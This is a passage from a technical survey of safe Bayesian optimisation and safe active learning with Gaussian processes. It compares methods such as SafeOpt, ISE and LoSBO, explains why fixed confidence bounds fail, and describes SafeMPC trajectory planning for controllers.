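This test is better evidence of efficient learning than of strict safety. The comparison used a tolerance α of at least 0.5, so a ramp could qualify with a predicted 50% chance of exceeding the limit. This was workable because the system interrupted any ramp on which the pressure passed 18 MPa. The safety GP also started from a prior mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives any unexplored setting a 98% probability of being unsafe. The constraint still matters, since more than 40% of trajectories on a simulated problem were unsafe without it.

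A theorem in the same paper shows that the learner's uncertainty, measured by the determinant of Σ and averaged over the first n ramps, falls at least as fast as (ln n)^(d+1)/n, where d is the number of inputs. This applies only to the region the safety constraint lets the learner explore, so a learner that never left its initial region would also satisfy the theorem. The rate also describes only the long run. With seven inputs, (ln n)⁸/n rises until n is about 3,000, so it gives no useful limit for an experiment with 250 ramps.

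Choosing the most uncertain point selects the border of the input space too often, because points there have neighbours on one side only and their variance tends to stay high. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (2025) uses a modified entropy criterion to shift measurements inwards. It also does the computationally intensive optimisation before the experiment, by training a neural network on functions simulated from GPs. During the experiment, the network directly outputs each point to measure.

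### When the learner can choose only the starting state

In some systems, the learner cannot measure the unknown function at a point of its choice. *Safe Active Learning for Gaussian Differential Equations* (Glass, Ensinger and Zimmer, 2024) considers a state x that changes continuously according to dx/dt = g(x), where g is unknown. The learner picks an initial state, lets the system run and records a noisy time series y. The best initial state is the one whose time series carries the most information about g. Because the measurement noise is the same for every initial state, the learner can find it by maximising the entropy of the whole time series.

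This entropy has no closed formula, because a GP over g does not produce Gaussian trajectories. Glass and colleagues estimate it by drawing K functions from the GP, solving the differential equation for each to get a trajectory xˡ, and adding noise to get a simulated series yᵐ. The estimate is

H(y) ≈ −(1/K) Σₘ ln[ (1/K) Σₗ N(yᵐ | xˡ, σ²) ],

where N(yᵐ | xˡ, σ²) is the probability density of series m if trajectory l were the true one and the noise had variance σ². The estimate is high when the simulated trajectories spread far apart, so that each series fits few of them. The same simulations provide the safety check, which requires a chosen share of the trajectories to stay within the limits at every recorded time.

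The method's first test was a simulated Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear system with two state variables, both of which had to stay between −4 and 4. The learner had a good model after two or three measurements, while learning from randomly chosen initial states took much longer. The method also beat random choice on a predator-prey population model. Both systems were small and simulated, and random choice was the only baseline.

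### SafeOpt: possible maximisers and expanders

An engineer who only wants the best gain does not need an accurate model everywhere. SafeOpt, the algorithm of Sui and colleagues, limits its measurements to safe points that might be the best one or might enlarge the safe set. In its original form, one function f represents both performance and safety, and a point is safe if f is at least h. Fiedler and colleagues write the two sets as

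Mₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : uₜ(x) ≥ max ℓₜ(x') over all x' ∈ Sₜ },

Gₜ = { x ∈ Sₜ : uₜ(x) − L|x − x'| ≥ h for some x' outside Sₜ }.

Here Sₜ is the safe set in round t, uₜ and ℓₜ are the upper and lower confidence bounds, and L is the Lipschitz constant.

Mₜ contains the possible maximisers. If some safe gain has a lower bound of 1.2, a gain with an upper bound of 1.1 cannot be the best, so it is excluded. Gₜ contains the expanders. Suppose h = 0, L = 2 and a safe gain has an upper bound of 0.6. If its true value were that high, every gain within 0.3 of it would also be safe. The gain is therefore an expander if an uncertified gain lies within that distance. Measuring an expander can lead to better gains even if the expander itself cannot be the best.

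In each round, SafeOpt computes Sₜ, Mₜ and Gₜ, then measures at the point in Mₜ or Gₜ with the widest confidence interval, uₜ(x) − ℓₜ(x). For a single GP prediction, this width is 2βσ(x). SafeOpt still picks the most uncertain point, but from fewer candidates.

SafeOpt's guarantee of converging to the best result it can safely reach depends on valid choices of β and L. The reachable set starts with the safe seed. Assuming the learner knows f there to within a small error ε, the set grows to include every point that the Lipschitz condition then proves safe. This step repeats, assuming the learner knows f equally well at the new points, until the set stops growing. SafeOpt finds the best point in this set, which may be worse than the best safe point overall.

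The algorithm needs a finite list of candidate points. In two-dimensional tests, Bottero and colleagues used 700 values per dimension, or 490,000 points. In five dimensions, the same spacing would require about 170 trillion points.

StageOpt, from *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), separates exploration from optimisation. For a fixed number of steps, it measures only at the most uncertain expander. It then stops expanding the safe set and searches for the best point inside it. Because the second stage can use any standard optimisation method, StageOpt adapts easily to other problems, such as learning from a user's preferences between settings.

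StageOpt may waste many measurements on parts of the safe set that are unlikely to contain the best point. In *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) criticize earlier safe methods in general for learning whether every decision is safe, even when it has no bearing on the goal. *Goal-oriented safe active learning for predictive control using Bayesian recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a soft constraint to encourage the controller to enter uncertain operating regions, but only up to a set level of uncertainty, while it pursues its main control task.

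### Measuring what reveals most about safety

SafeOpt and StageOpt rank their candidates by uncertainty about the value of f. To enlarge the safe set, however, the learner only needs to know whether f is above or below the threshold. Bottero and colleagues' method, Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration (ISE), is built on that narrower question. For any input z, they define the indicator

Ψ(z) = 1 if f(z) ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise.

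If p is the probability that z is unsafe under the GP, Φ(−μ(z)/σ(z)), the entropy of the indicator is

H(Ψ(z)) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

The entropy is highest, at ln 2 (0.693 nats), when z is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and approaches zero as the answer becomes certain. For the drone at z = 0.75, p is 4.5% and the entropy is 0.183 nats.

The learner cannot fly at an uncertified z, but it can fly at a safe x nearby. The value of that flight is the expected drop in the indicator's entropy, which is the mutual information between the measurement y at x and Ψ(z):

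I(y; Ψ(z)) = H(Ψ(z)) − E_y[ H(Ψ(z) | y) ].

The average over possible results y has no exact formula, so Bottero and colleagues approximate the entropy first. Let r = μ(z)/σ(z), the distance of the prediction from the threshold in standard deviations. For small r, the entropy is close to ln 2 − r²/π. A bell-shaped curve that starts the same way is

H(Ψ(z)) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−c r²), with c = 1/(π ln 2) ≈ 0.459.

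At z = 0.75, r is 1.70 and the approximation gives 0.184, very close to the exact 0.183.

The average is now easy to calculate. A measurement at x shifts the mean at z by an amount that is itself Gaussian, and the average of a bell-shaped curve over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Let q be the fraction of the variance at z that the measurement would remove:

q = ρ² σ²(x) / (σ²(x) + λ),

where ρ is the correlation between f(x) and f(z) under the current model and λ is the noise variance at x. Then

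I(y; Ψ(z)) ≈ ln 2 · [ exp(−c r²) − √((1 − q)/(1 − aq)) · exp(−c r²/(1 − aq)) ],

with a = 1 − 2c ≈ 0.082. The information rises with q and falls as r moves away from zero. A useful z is therefore close enough to x for the measurement to bear on it, and close enough to the threshold for its safety to be in doubt.

ISE searches over both inputs at once:

xₙₑₓₜ = argmax over x ∈ S of max over all z of I(y; Ψ(z)).

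The measured input x must lie in the safe set S, but z may lie anywhere. The table applies the approximation to the drone. Its last three columns give the information, in nats, that a flight at each x would provide about the safety of z.

| z | Probability unsafe | Entropy of Ψ(z) | From x = 0 | From x = 0.5 | From x = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.3% | 0.022 | < 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
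| 0.75 | 4.5% | 0.184 | < 0.001 | 0.136 | 0.154 |
| 1.10 | 17% | 0.452 | < 0.001 | 0.230 | 0.280 |
| 3.00 | 49% | 0.693 | < 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The best pair is x = 0.66 and z ≈ 1.1. The safety of a gain of 3 is much more uncertain, but no permitted flight would reveal much about it. If the margin measured at 0.66 matched the model's prediction of 1.20, the lower bound at 1.1 would rise to 0.18 and the engineer could fly there next. A flight at 0.5 that also matched its prediction would leave the lower bound at 1.1 just below zero.

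### Where uncertainty about the function misleads

In this example, picking the largest σ would also have sent the drone to x = 0.66. Uncertainty about f is often a reasonable proxy for information about safety, because a measurement that reveals more about f usually reveals more about which side of the threshold f is on. But a learner can be very unsure of f's value at a point and still be certain that the point is safe.

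Bottero and colleagues demonstrate this with the function f(x) = e^(−x) + 0.05. For negative x it rises far above the threshold, and for positive x it approaches the threshold without reaching it. A good explorer should quickly certify the negative side and then work outwards on the positive side. If StageOpt's Lipschitz constant is too low, it treats nearly every point as an expander and wastes measurements on the negative side. If the constant is too high, StageOpt may find no expanders once f gets close to the threshold. ISE needs no Lipschitz constant and kept measuring near the boundary.

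The proxy also fails when some measurements are noisier than others. Suppose the drone's engineer may lower the gain as well as raise it. By symmetry, the safe set then also has an edge at x = −0.66, and σ is 0.60 at both edges. Let the noise variance be 0.5 at lower gains and 0.01 at higher ones.

| | x = −0.66 | x = 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of f(x) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Predictive entropy of the measurement (nats) | 1.34 | 0.92 |
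| Most information about the safety of any z (nats) | 0.09 | 0.28 |

A rule based on σ ranks the two flights equally. A rule based on the total entropy of the measurement selects the lower gain, because it counts noise as information. ISE selects the higher gain, which provides three times as much information about safety. The noise variance λ enters the ISE formula through q, so a noisier measurement counts for less.

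### How ISE performed

In their main comparison, Bottero and colleagues drew 100 random functions of two inputs from a GP and gave each method 100 measurements per function. They changed StageOpt to certify points as safe from the GP's confidence bounds, as ISE does, so the two methods differed mainly in their selection rule. ISE certified at least as much of the domain as StageOpt did with any of the Lipschitz constants they tried. But it did only about as well as a 2016 heuristic by Berkenkamp and colleagues, which also needs no Lipschitz constant. That heuristic counts a point as an expander if a measurement there equal to the GP's upper confidence bound would enlarge the safe set. On average, the methods violated the constraint in 0.01% to 0.05% of measurements.

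ISE had a clearer advantage when noise was uneven. The test function had nine or ten inputs and two equally good optima on opposite sides of the safe seed, with a noise variance of 0.05 on one side and 0.5 on the other. Averaged over 70 runs, ISE came closer to the safe optimum than the StageOpt-like methods did in the same number of measurements. Those methods did not account for the difference in noise and stayed closer to the starting point. Each method searched only along randomly chosen lines, because ISE would otherwise have had to search over x and z together, a difficult optimisation with twice as many variables as the original problem.

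Bottero and colleagues also looked for safe settings for simulated controllers. One controller, with three parameters, had to balance a pole on a moving cart without letting it tilt by more than 0.28 radians. ISE and StageOpt learned at a similar rate over 100 runs, and both eventually certified the whole safe set. But 5.5% of ISE's measurements and 5.02% of StageOpt's were unsafe. Both methods used β = 2, which would limit the risk to 2.3% per measurement if the GP were calibrated, and ISE's selection rule did not correct the safety model.

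The theorem in the 2022 paper is weaker than SafeOpt's. It shows that if the safe set eventually stops growing, and the predicted values inside it stay bounded, then the variance inside it falls below any chosen level after enough measurements. The proof relies on z being allowed to equal x. Measuring a safe point that stayed uncertain would keep giving some information about that point's safety, so ISE would eventually measure it. The theorem does not show that ISE finds every safe point it could reach.

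The number of measurements in the theorem can also be enormous. A point far above the threshold is almost certainly safe, so ISE gains very little from measuring it again just to estimate its value more precisely. For the drone, with predicted margins of up to 1.5 and a target standard deviation of 0.1, the formula gives more than 10⁴⁵ measurements.

### Searching for the optimum at the same time

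ISE enlarges the safe set but does not look for the best setting inside it. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, combine it with Max-Value Entropy Search (MES), a method by Zi Wang and Stefanie Jegelka. MES measures where the result should reveal most about f*, the highest value of the performance function f. A separate function s now represents safety, so Ψ(z) refers to s(z). The combined method, ISE-BO, chooses

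xₙₑₓₜ = argmax over x ∈ S of max{ max over z of I(y; Ψ(z)), I(y; f*) }.

Both quantities are information gains in nats, so the learner can compare them and choose the larger. It expands the safe set while that is more informative, and otherwise refines its estimate of the optimum. Unlike StageOpt, it doesn't need a fixed time to switch from one to the other. Bottero and colleagues note that the comparison works best when performance and safety have similar scales.

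MES alone can miss the best setting, even when restricted to measuring inside the safe set. Suppose the best setting lies beyond the right edge of the safe set, but performance at that edge is poor. MES won't measure there because the current optimum is almost certainly elsewhere, so it never finds the better setting beyond the edge.

Tests on 50 random problems, each with two inputs and 100 measurements, support this. When one function represented both performance and safety, MES restricted to the safe set did about as well as ISE-BO, because the edge of the safe set was often also a promising place to look for the optimum. When the two functions were independent, restricted MES did very poorly. ISE-BO and SafeOpt achieved similar results in both cases. Unrestricted MES violated the constraint hundreds of times as often as either of them.

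ISE-BO also performed about as well as SafeOpt in tuning a simulated rotary pendulum over 30 runs. It did better on versions of the uneven-noise problem with four and six inputs. It also did better on a function whose optimum lay beyond a long stretch only just above the safety threshold, which SafeOpt crossed efficiently only with a suitable Lipschitz constant. The evidence for the information-based rule therefore comes mostly from problems where the noise is uneven or no good Lipschitz constant is available.

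The 2024 paper also closes much of the theoretical gap. It defines the reachable set without a Lipschitz constant. The definition starts from the safe seed and adds a point only if that point would be certified by every GP whose confidence bounds contain the true function and whose remaining error on the current set is at most ε. Repeating this step gives the largest reachable safe set, and ISE eventually certifies all of it with probability at least 1 − δ. A second theorem, for a simplified version of MES, shows that the combined rule also certifies the best reachable point and reduces the uncertainty about its value below any chosen level. Both proofs assume finitely many candidate points, although a main attraction of the method is that it can search a continuous space without a grid.

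## What happens when the confidence bounds are wrong

The safety guarantees described so far hold only while the true function stays inside the confidence bounds. If the function falls below its lower bound, the learner may run an unsafe experiment that its model had classified as safe.

Most software sets β to a constant because the guaranteed value is often too cautious to permit much exploration. Fiedler and colleagues list published versions of SafeOpt that fix β at 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation that used a valid bound. These versions have no guarantee, though they have worked in many robot experiments. An engineer can't safely find a good β by trial and error, because β is supposed to keep the trials safe.

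### How often β = 2 fails

To measure the risk, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they drew 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP to each data set, and checked whether the function stayed within two standard deviations of the GP mean everywhere. On average, the function left that range in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

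That standard deviation would be only about 45 if every function had the same 27% chance of leaving the bounds. The much larger actual value means that the bounds almost always failed for some functions and almost never for others. An engineer with a single machine is dealing with a single function, and if it is one for which the bounds almost always fail, collecting a fresh data set will not help.

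The set-up mostly favoured the method. The GP had the same kernel and length scale that had generated the functions, and the noise was independent and Gaussian, as GP regression assumes. But the test was harsh in one respect, because all the measurements came from the interval between 0 and 1, a quarter of the range that Fiedler and colleagues checked. Far from the data, the bounds for β = 2 are −2 and 2, while a function with a norm of 10 can reach values as high as 10. Some of the failures may therefore have occurred in regions a cautious learner would not yet have explored.

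In a second experiment, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt itself on a function generated in the same way. They set the safety threshold slightly below the function's average value and gave the algorithm a valid Lipschitz constant, computed from the true function with a 10% margin. With β = 2, safety violations occurred in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.62%). That was also the highest rate in a wider comparison of 100 functions, with 10,000 runs on each, where the average was 3.95%.

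The comparison also included SafeOpt with the computable formula for β, a version that Fiedler and colleagues call Real-β-SafeOpt. The formula requires an upper bound B on the function's norm, and the true norm was 10.

| Choice of β | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation (average) | Runs with a violation (worst function) | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
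| Formula with B = 2.5 | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula with B = 10 | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Formula with B = 20 | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

With the correct norm, there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs never began exploring. A large norm bound B can cause this, as in the drone example. When the engineer assumed B = 2, one flight certified gains up to 0.26 length scales away. With B = 10, β rises to 13.3 and that distance shrinks to 0.05 length scales. With B = 20, the lower bound is negative even at the gain the drone has just flown, so the flight certifies nothing new.

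Setting B too low is dangerous. With B = 2.5, the formula was supposed to keep the chance of a violation below 1%, yet 1,338 of 10,000 runs on the worst function had one.

### Why engineers cannot supply the norm

The safety of Real-β-SafeOpt therefore depends on B being a correct upper bound on the function's RKHS norm. There are many ways to express this norm. For common kernels, it is a kind of energy that gives extra weight to the rapidly varying parts of a function. But calculating it from these expressions requires the function, which is unknown. Fiedler and colleagues found no realistic, non-trivial case in which anyone had turned practical knowledge of a system into a number for B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) tells control engineers that nobody can currently do this reliably.

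Choosing a high value for the norm does not solve the problem, because a value that is far too high stops exploration. Few engineers understand the norm well enough to tell whether 10, for example, is high enough to be safe for their machine.

The true function's norm must be at least as large as the norm of the least complex function that fits the data, so B is too low if it falls below that value. Measurements can't confirm that B is high enough, though, because the function may drop sharply between two measured points or just beyond the last one.

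Sharp drops are especially likely near the edge of the safe region. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a system whose state is multiplied by a constant *a* at every step. With *a* = 0.9999 the state shrinks towards zero, and with *a* = 1.0001 it grows without limit. A tiny change in *a* therefore makes a huge difference to performance in the region where the learner has not yet been allowed to measure.

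### Wrong length scales and refitted kernels

The kernel can be wrong too. Fiedler and colleagues repeated their experiments with functions from a Matérn kernel and gave the GP a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, although the target was at most 1%. They also report 943 violations in 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower rate than the average, so one of the figures must be a mistake, but both are far above the target. A length scale five times too short reduced performance more than one that was too long. Using a squared-exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance as long as the length scale was right.

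Assuming too long a length scale is dangerous because the model then relies too heavily on distant measurements. After one flight, the drone's model estimated a 0.3% risk for flying with a gain of 0.5. If the true length scale were a quarter of the assumed one, the calculated risk would be 42%.

Engineers usually refit the length scale as data arrive, although the guarantees assume a fixed kernel. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, warn that refitting strongly affects safety, especially when there are few data points. They refit anyway, because it is standard practice and has worked better for them than keeping the values fixed. The risk is probably greatest early on, because the first measurements all come from near the safe seed, where the machine may respond smoothly, and a length scale fitted to them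 can be too long for the edge of the safe region.

Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer point out another problem that can occur even with a reasonable model. They require a predicted 97.7% probability that each new point is safe. That probability applies to a point drawn at random, but the learner selects points deliberately, and those points may be unsafe more often. In their experiments, the share of safe measurements stayed above 95%, which they consider acceptable.

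### Systems that change over time

Even a valid bound goes out of date if the machine changes. Sensors drift as they get dirty, and some systems behave differently in summer and winter. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer handle this by making time an input to the model, so the output is y = f(x, t). The learner can choose the setting x but not the time t.

Suppose the drone's safety margin changes gradually, and its kernel includes a factor exp(−(t − t')²/2τ²), where τ is the time over which the margin changes substantially. After τ/2, the gain the drone flew first is as uncertain as an untried gain half a length scale away was at the start, and its lower bound for β = 2 has fallen from 1.29 to 0.35. After 3τ/4, the bound is −0.20 and the engineer may no longer fly at that gain, even though the drone once flew safely there. To keep the gain certified, the engineer must take a new measurement before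 the bound falls below zero.

Methods that assume a fixed system can fail when the system changes over time. SafeOpt keeps the highest lower bound it has found for each input, and that bound can become wrong if the function later falls. The safe seed may also become unsafe, leaving the learner with no input it can safely return to.

Drift also changes which measurements are most useful. A measurement at the point with the highest entropy, often on the border of the input space, may reveal little about how the rest of the system will behave later. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer instead choose the measurement that leaves the lowest average variance over all relevant settings, now and in the future. For many common kernels, they can calculate this average exactly. Their method learned better models in two simulated problems, one with drift and one with seasonal changes, and in an engine calibration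 task. When they removed the seasonal change from a test, entropy did better. The method still relies on a kernel that describes how fast the system changes, and an error in τ can do as much harm as an error in the length scale.

### What the repairs assume

Researchers have proposed several repairs. Each replaces a hard-to-justify assumption with a different one, and all of them still need a safe seed.

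| Repair | What it replaces | What must still be known |
|---|---|---|
| Real-β-SafeOpt | A hand-picked β | A limit on the norm, the kernel, the size of the noise and a Lipschitz constant |
| LoSBO | The norm and the kernel, as far as safety is concerned | A Lipschitz constant and the largest possible noise |
| Estimating the norm from data | A guessed limit on the norm | The kernel, the size of the noise and a way to generate functions that are typical of the true one |
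| Online conformal prediction | All assumptions about the safety function | How many violations are tolerable, and how to detect them |
| Function-based bounds | The norm and the Lipschitz constant | A probability distribution over possible functions, and one over the noise |

### Relying on a slope limit alone

Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal is Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO). After measuring y at a setting x, it certifies every setting x' for which

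y − E − L|x − x'| ≥ h,

where E is the largest error the noise can cause, L is the Lipschitz constant and h is the safety threshold. The proof takes one line. The true value at x is at least y − E, and on the way to x' it can fall by at most L times the distance.

Suppose the drone's noise never exceeds E = 0.3 and the slope limit L is 2. The measured margin of 1.5 then certifies every gain out to 0.60, compared with 0.48 for the guaranteed GP bound combined with the same slope limit. If E and L are correct, the result is certain, not just highly probable. But Gaussian noise has no maximum, so the bound E is an additional assumption.

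LoSBO uses the GP only to choose which certified setting to try next. The engineer can change β or refit the kernel at any time without affecting safety. In the comparison of 100 functions, LoSBO had no violations, failed to start in only 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.9%, better than every version of SafeOpt in the table above. It used β = 2 to choose its experiments, which led to more aggressive exploration than a valid β would have.

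These tests gave every algorithm a Lipschitz constant L computed from the true function, so they show that LoSBO works when L is right, but not how badly it fails when L is too low. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues object that L and the noise limit are usually unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. In their example of the state multiplied by a, performance changes so steeply near a = 1 that a value of L valid everywhere might be too large for LoSBO to explore at all.

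LoSBO also lacks a proof that it will find the best setting it can safely reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it could fail to explore properly in unusual cases, though they saw no such failures in their experiments. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB searches a continuous space without a grid. It did slightly worse than LoSBO in one dimension, and Fiedler and colleagues also ran it on test problems with up to ten dimensions.

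### Estimating the norm from data

Another option is to keep the GP bounds but estimate B from the data. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) does this by generating many random functions that pass through the measurements, allowing for noise. Each function is a sum of kernel-shaped bumps, so its norm is easy to calculate. The algorithm averages these norms and adds a margin for the limited number of functions. It also trains a neural network on simulated runs to make a first estimate, which it raises if it is too low.

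The estimate becomes less cautious as data accumulate. For a function whose true norm was 1, PACSBO required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50. It also estimates separate norms for smaller regions around the data, so a rough area doesn't limit exploration in a smooth one.

The guarantee assumes that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of the random functions. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann acknowledge that this can fail, for example when the true norm is very large, there are few data and the random bumps are too small. In one test they deliberately made the bumps too small for a function with a norm of 2. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 made unsafe measurements, while PACSBO stayed safe. But the guarantee meant little with such small bumps, so PACSBO probably stayed safe because of the neural network.

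The 2025 method from Tokmak and colleagues draws 1,000 random functions and uses one of the highest norms among them instead of the average. If the true norm comes from the same distribution as the random ones, it is unlikely to exceed nearly all of them. With the paper's settings, the theorem gives 99% confidence that the probability of every experiment being safe is at least 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%. This is a weak guarantee for a machine that must never fail, and raising it would make the norm estimate more cautious.

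In a test on 200 functions with norms between 1 and 10, the method underestimated the norm twice, well within the permitted 10%. However, the test functions were sums of randomly placed bumps, like the functions the method generates. On another function, with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe measurements with B = 1 and failed to find the optimum in time with B = 25. The new method found the optimum without any unsafe measurements.

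Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem requires random functions drawn from the same process that produced the real machine. Nobody can sample from that process, so the random functions used in practice amount to a prior belief about the machine. The engineer no longer has to guess a norm but must still decide which functions are plausible.

### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Conformal prediction sets a model's error margins from the errors the model has made, rather than from the model's own estimate of its uncertainty. Suppose a model has made 99 predictions on data it was not trained on, and a new case comes from the same source. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so there is a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. This holds for any model and any noise distribution.

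This argument breaks down in safe exploration, because the learner deliberately chooses settings unlike those it has already tried. Online conformal prediction gets around the problem by adjusting the margin after every result. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, use it to adjust β. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, keeps a running score

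Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ + η(eₜ − a),

where eₜ is 1 if experiment t violated the constraint and 0 otherwise, a is a target rate and η sets how strongly the score reacts. A higher score gives a higher β. When Δ reaches 1, β becomes infinite and the learner may use only the safe seed.

With 50 experiments, a tolerated violation rate of 30%, η = 2 and a starting score of zero, the target a is about 0.28. The learner begins with β = 0, which permits any setting whose predicted margin is not negative. If the first experiment is unsafe, the score jumps to 1.45 and the learner must return to the seed. After one safe experiment there, β is 1.6, and after a second safe experiment it is 0.45.

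The guarantee follows from this retreat. No violation can occur while the score is 1 or more, so the score can't rise much above 1. Because the score tracks how far the number of violations exceeds the target, that number is limited too. Zhang and colleagues set *a* slightly below the tolerated rate to allow for the overshoot. The proof needs no assumption about the safety function, and the guarantee holds even if the GP is badly wrong.

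In a simulation with a length scale three times too long, SafeOpt's violation rate was above 30% for much of the run. SAFE-BOCP stayed below its 30% limit throughout and reached 97.5% of the best possible value by experiment 20. SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5% by experiment 25.

If safety measurements are noisy, the learner may mistake a violation for a safe result. Zhang and colleagues therefore count any reading below a positive margin as a violation. For Gaussian errors, the margin must be about 2.6 times the noise's standard deviation to give a 90% chance of catching every violation in 25 experiments. To set the margin, the designer must know how likely large errors are or estimate this from samples of the noise.

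The method limits how many violations occur but not how bad they are. In one test, it recommended films, and a rating below 4 out of 5 counted as unsafe. A 10% violation rate may be acceptable there, but not for a drone that breaks the first time it hits a wall.

### Bounds from sampled functions

Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, do not use a norm. The engineer specifies a way to generate random functions, such as a sum of chosen shapes with random weights. The algorithm draws many of these functions and adjusts each to agree with the measurements minus a random sample of noise. The lowest and highest values among the adjusted functions at each setting become the confidence bounds.

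The number of functions needed depends on how reliable the bounds must be. In an example with 1,000 candidate settings, a 10% tolerated failure rate and 99.9% confidence, the standard theory required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of them touched the bounds. With a newer theorem, the algorithm can use the number of functions that touch the bounds to check whether the bounds are already good enough. It then needed 674 functions in its final round, or 1,877 including earlier attempts, and its bounds were tighter over most of the range.

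The method can handle functions with sudden jumps, which GPs with smooth kernels represent poorly. An engineer who knows that a machine switches abruptly between two modes can include such jumps among the shapes. But the theorem assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the adjusted samples, and Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues leave the effect of a wrong distribution to future work. The guarantee also applies to each round separately, so a 10% failure rate per round gives no useful limit on the total risk over 20 rounds.

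### Tests on a real pendulum

Tokmak and colleagues tested each of their three methods on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm and the controller balances a pendulum hinged to the arm's end. The learner adjusted two of the controller's gains, starting from settings known to be safe. PACSBO explored with 15 samples, the 2025 method ran for 30 iterations, and the 2026 method ran for 20. In the 2026 test, the arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its central position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. None of the three tests had a safety violation, and the two later methods found gains that controlled the pendulum much better than the initial ones.

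These results show that the methods can run on hardware and still leave room to learn, but the tests are too short to establish that the risk of a violation is low. If every experiment carried an independent 5% chance of a violation, the chance of seeing none would still be 46% over 15 experiments, 36% over 20 and 21% over 30. The reported hardware results also include no runs of SafeOpt with a fixed β, which might have avoided violations on the same pendulum too.

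## Planning whole trajectories under uncertain dynamics

In the experiments so far, the learner picks a setting, runs the machine and measures how safe the result was. A controller that acts many times a second has a harder problem, because the unknown function is now the dynamics. It has to predict where each action will take the machine, and every prediction after the first starts from an uncertain state. It also has to look beyond the next state to avoid situations like the one in the introduction, where the vehicle can no longer brake in time.

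Prediction errors compound over the steps of a plan. Suppose a model predicts the drone's next position to within 0.1 m, and any existing position error grows by a factor of 1.3 per step. An error of up to r then becomes up to 1.3r + 0.1 one step later. If the starting position is known exactly, the error can reach 0.10 m after one step, 0.40 m after three, 0.90 m after five and 4.3 m after ten. Feedback slows this growth. If the controller corrects deviations as they appear, so that each step shrinks the existing error to 60% of its size, the error is at most 0.23 m after five steps and never exceeds 0.25 m.

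### Enclosing every plausible next state

Model predictive control (MPC) plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one and then plans again from the new state. SafeMPC, the algorithm of Koller and colleagues, adds a GP to this scheme. It splits the dynamics into two parts,

x' = h(x, u) + g(x, u),

where h is an approximate model from physics and g is its unknown error. The GP learns g, with a separate prediction for each coordinate of the state. If the norm of g is below a known limit, the uniform bound μ ± βσ described earlier holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

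For a single known state, this gives a box that contains the next state. The following prediction has to start from every state in that box, so SafeMPC describes sets of states by ellipsoids,

E(p, Q) = { x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1 },

where p is the centre and the matrix Q sets the size and orientation. Ellipsoids are convenient because a linear map turns one into another. To get from one ellipsoid to the next, the algorithm takes three steps:

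1. It replaces h by its linear approximation at the centre p, with slope matrix A, and replaces g by the GP mean at p. This moves the centre to h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and changes the shape matrix to AQAᵀ.
2. It bounds what this approximation leaves out. For coordinate j, the error is at most βσⱼ(p, u) + ½Cⱼl² + Ll, where l is the distance from the centre to the farthest point of the ellipsoid. The first term is the model's uncertainty at the centre. The second covers the curvature of h, with Cⱼ limiting how fast its slope changes. The third covers the variation of g, with L limiting its slope.
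3. It encloses these errors in a second ellipsoid, adds that to the first, and encloses the sum in a new ellipsoid, because the sum of two ellipsoids is generally not one.

Repeating this gives a sequence R₀, R₁, …, R_T that contains the real trajectory. The enclosures make each ellipsoid somewhat larger than necessary, and the excess carries over to the next. The probability of error does not accumulate, however, because the GP bound holds for all inputs simultaneously, so the same δ applies to every step of every plan.

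A linear constraint aᵀx ≤ b, such as a flat wall, is then simple to check, because the whole ellipsoid satisfies it when aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ b. To keep the ellipsoids small, SafeMPC plans with feedback, u = K(x − p) + v, which pulls the state back towards the centre p. The designer fixes K beforehand, and the algorithm optimises only v.

*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) adds a second way to propagate the ellipsoids, which uses the slope of the GP mean instead of treating the mean as constant. The error terms then depend on limits on how fast σ and the slope of μ change, which a designer can compute from the GP. A separate limit on the slope of the unknown g is no longer needed.

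### Why a safe action always remains

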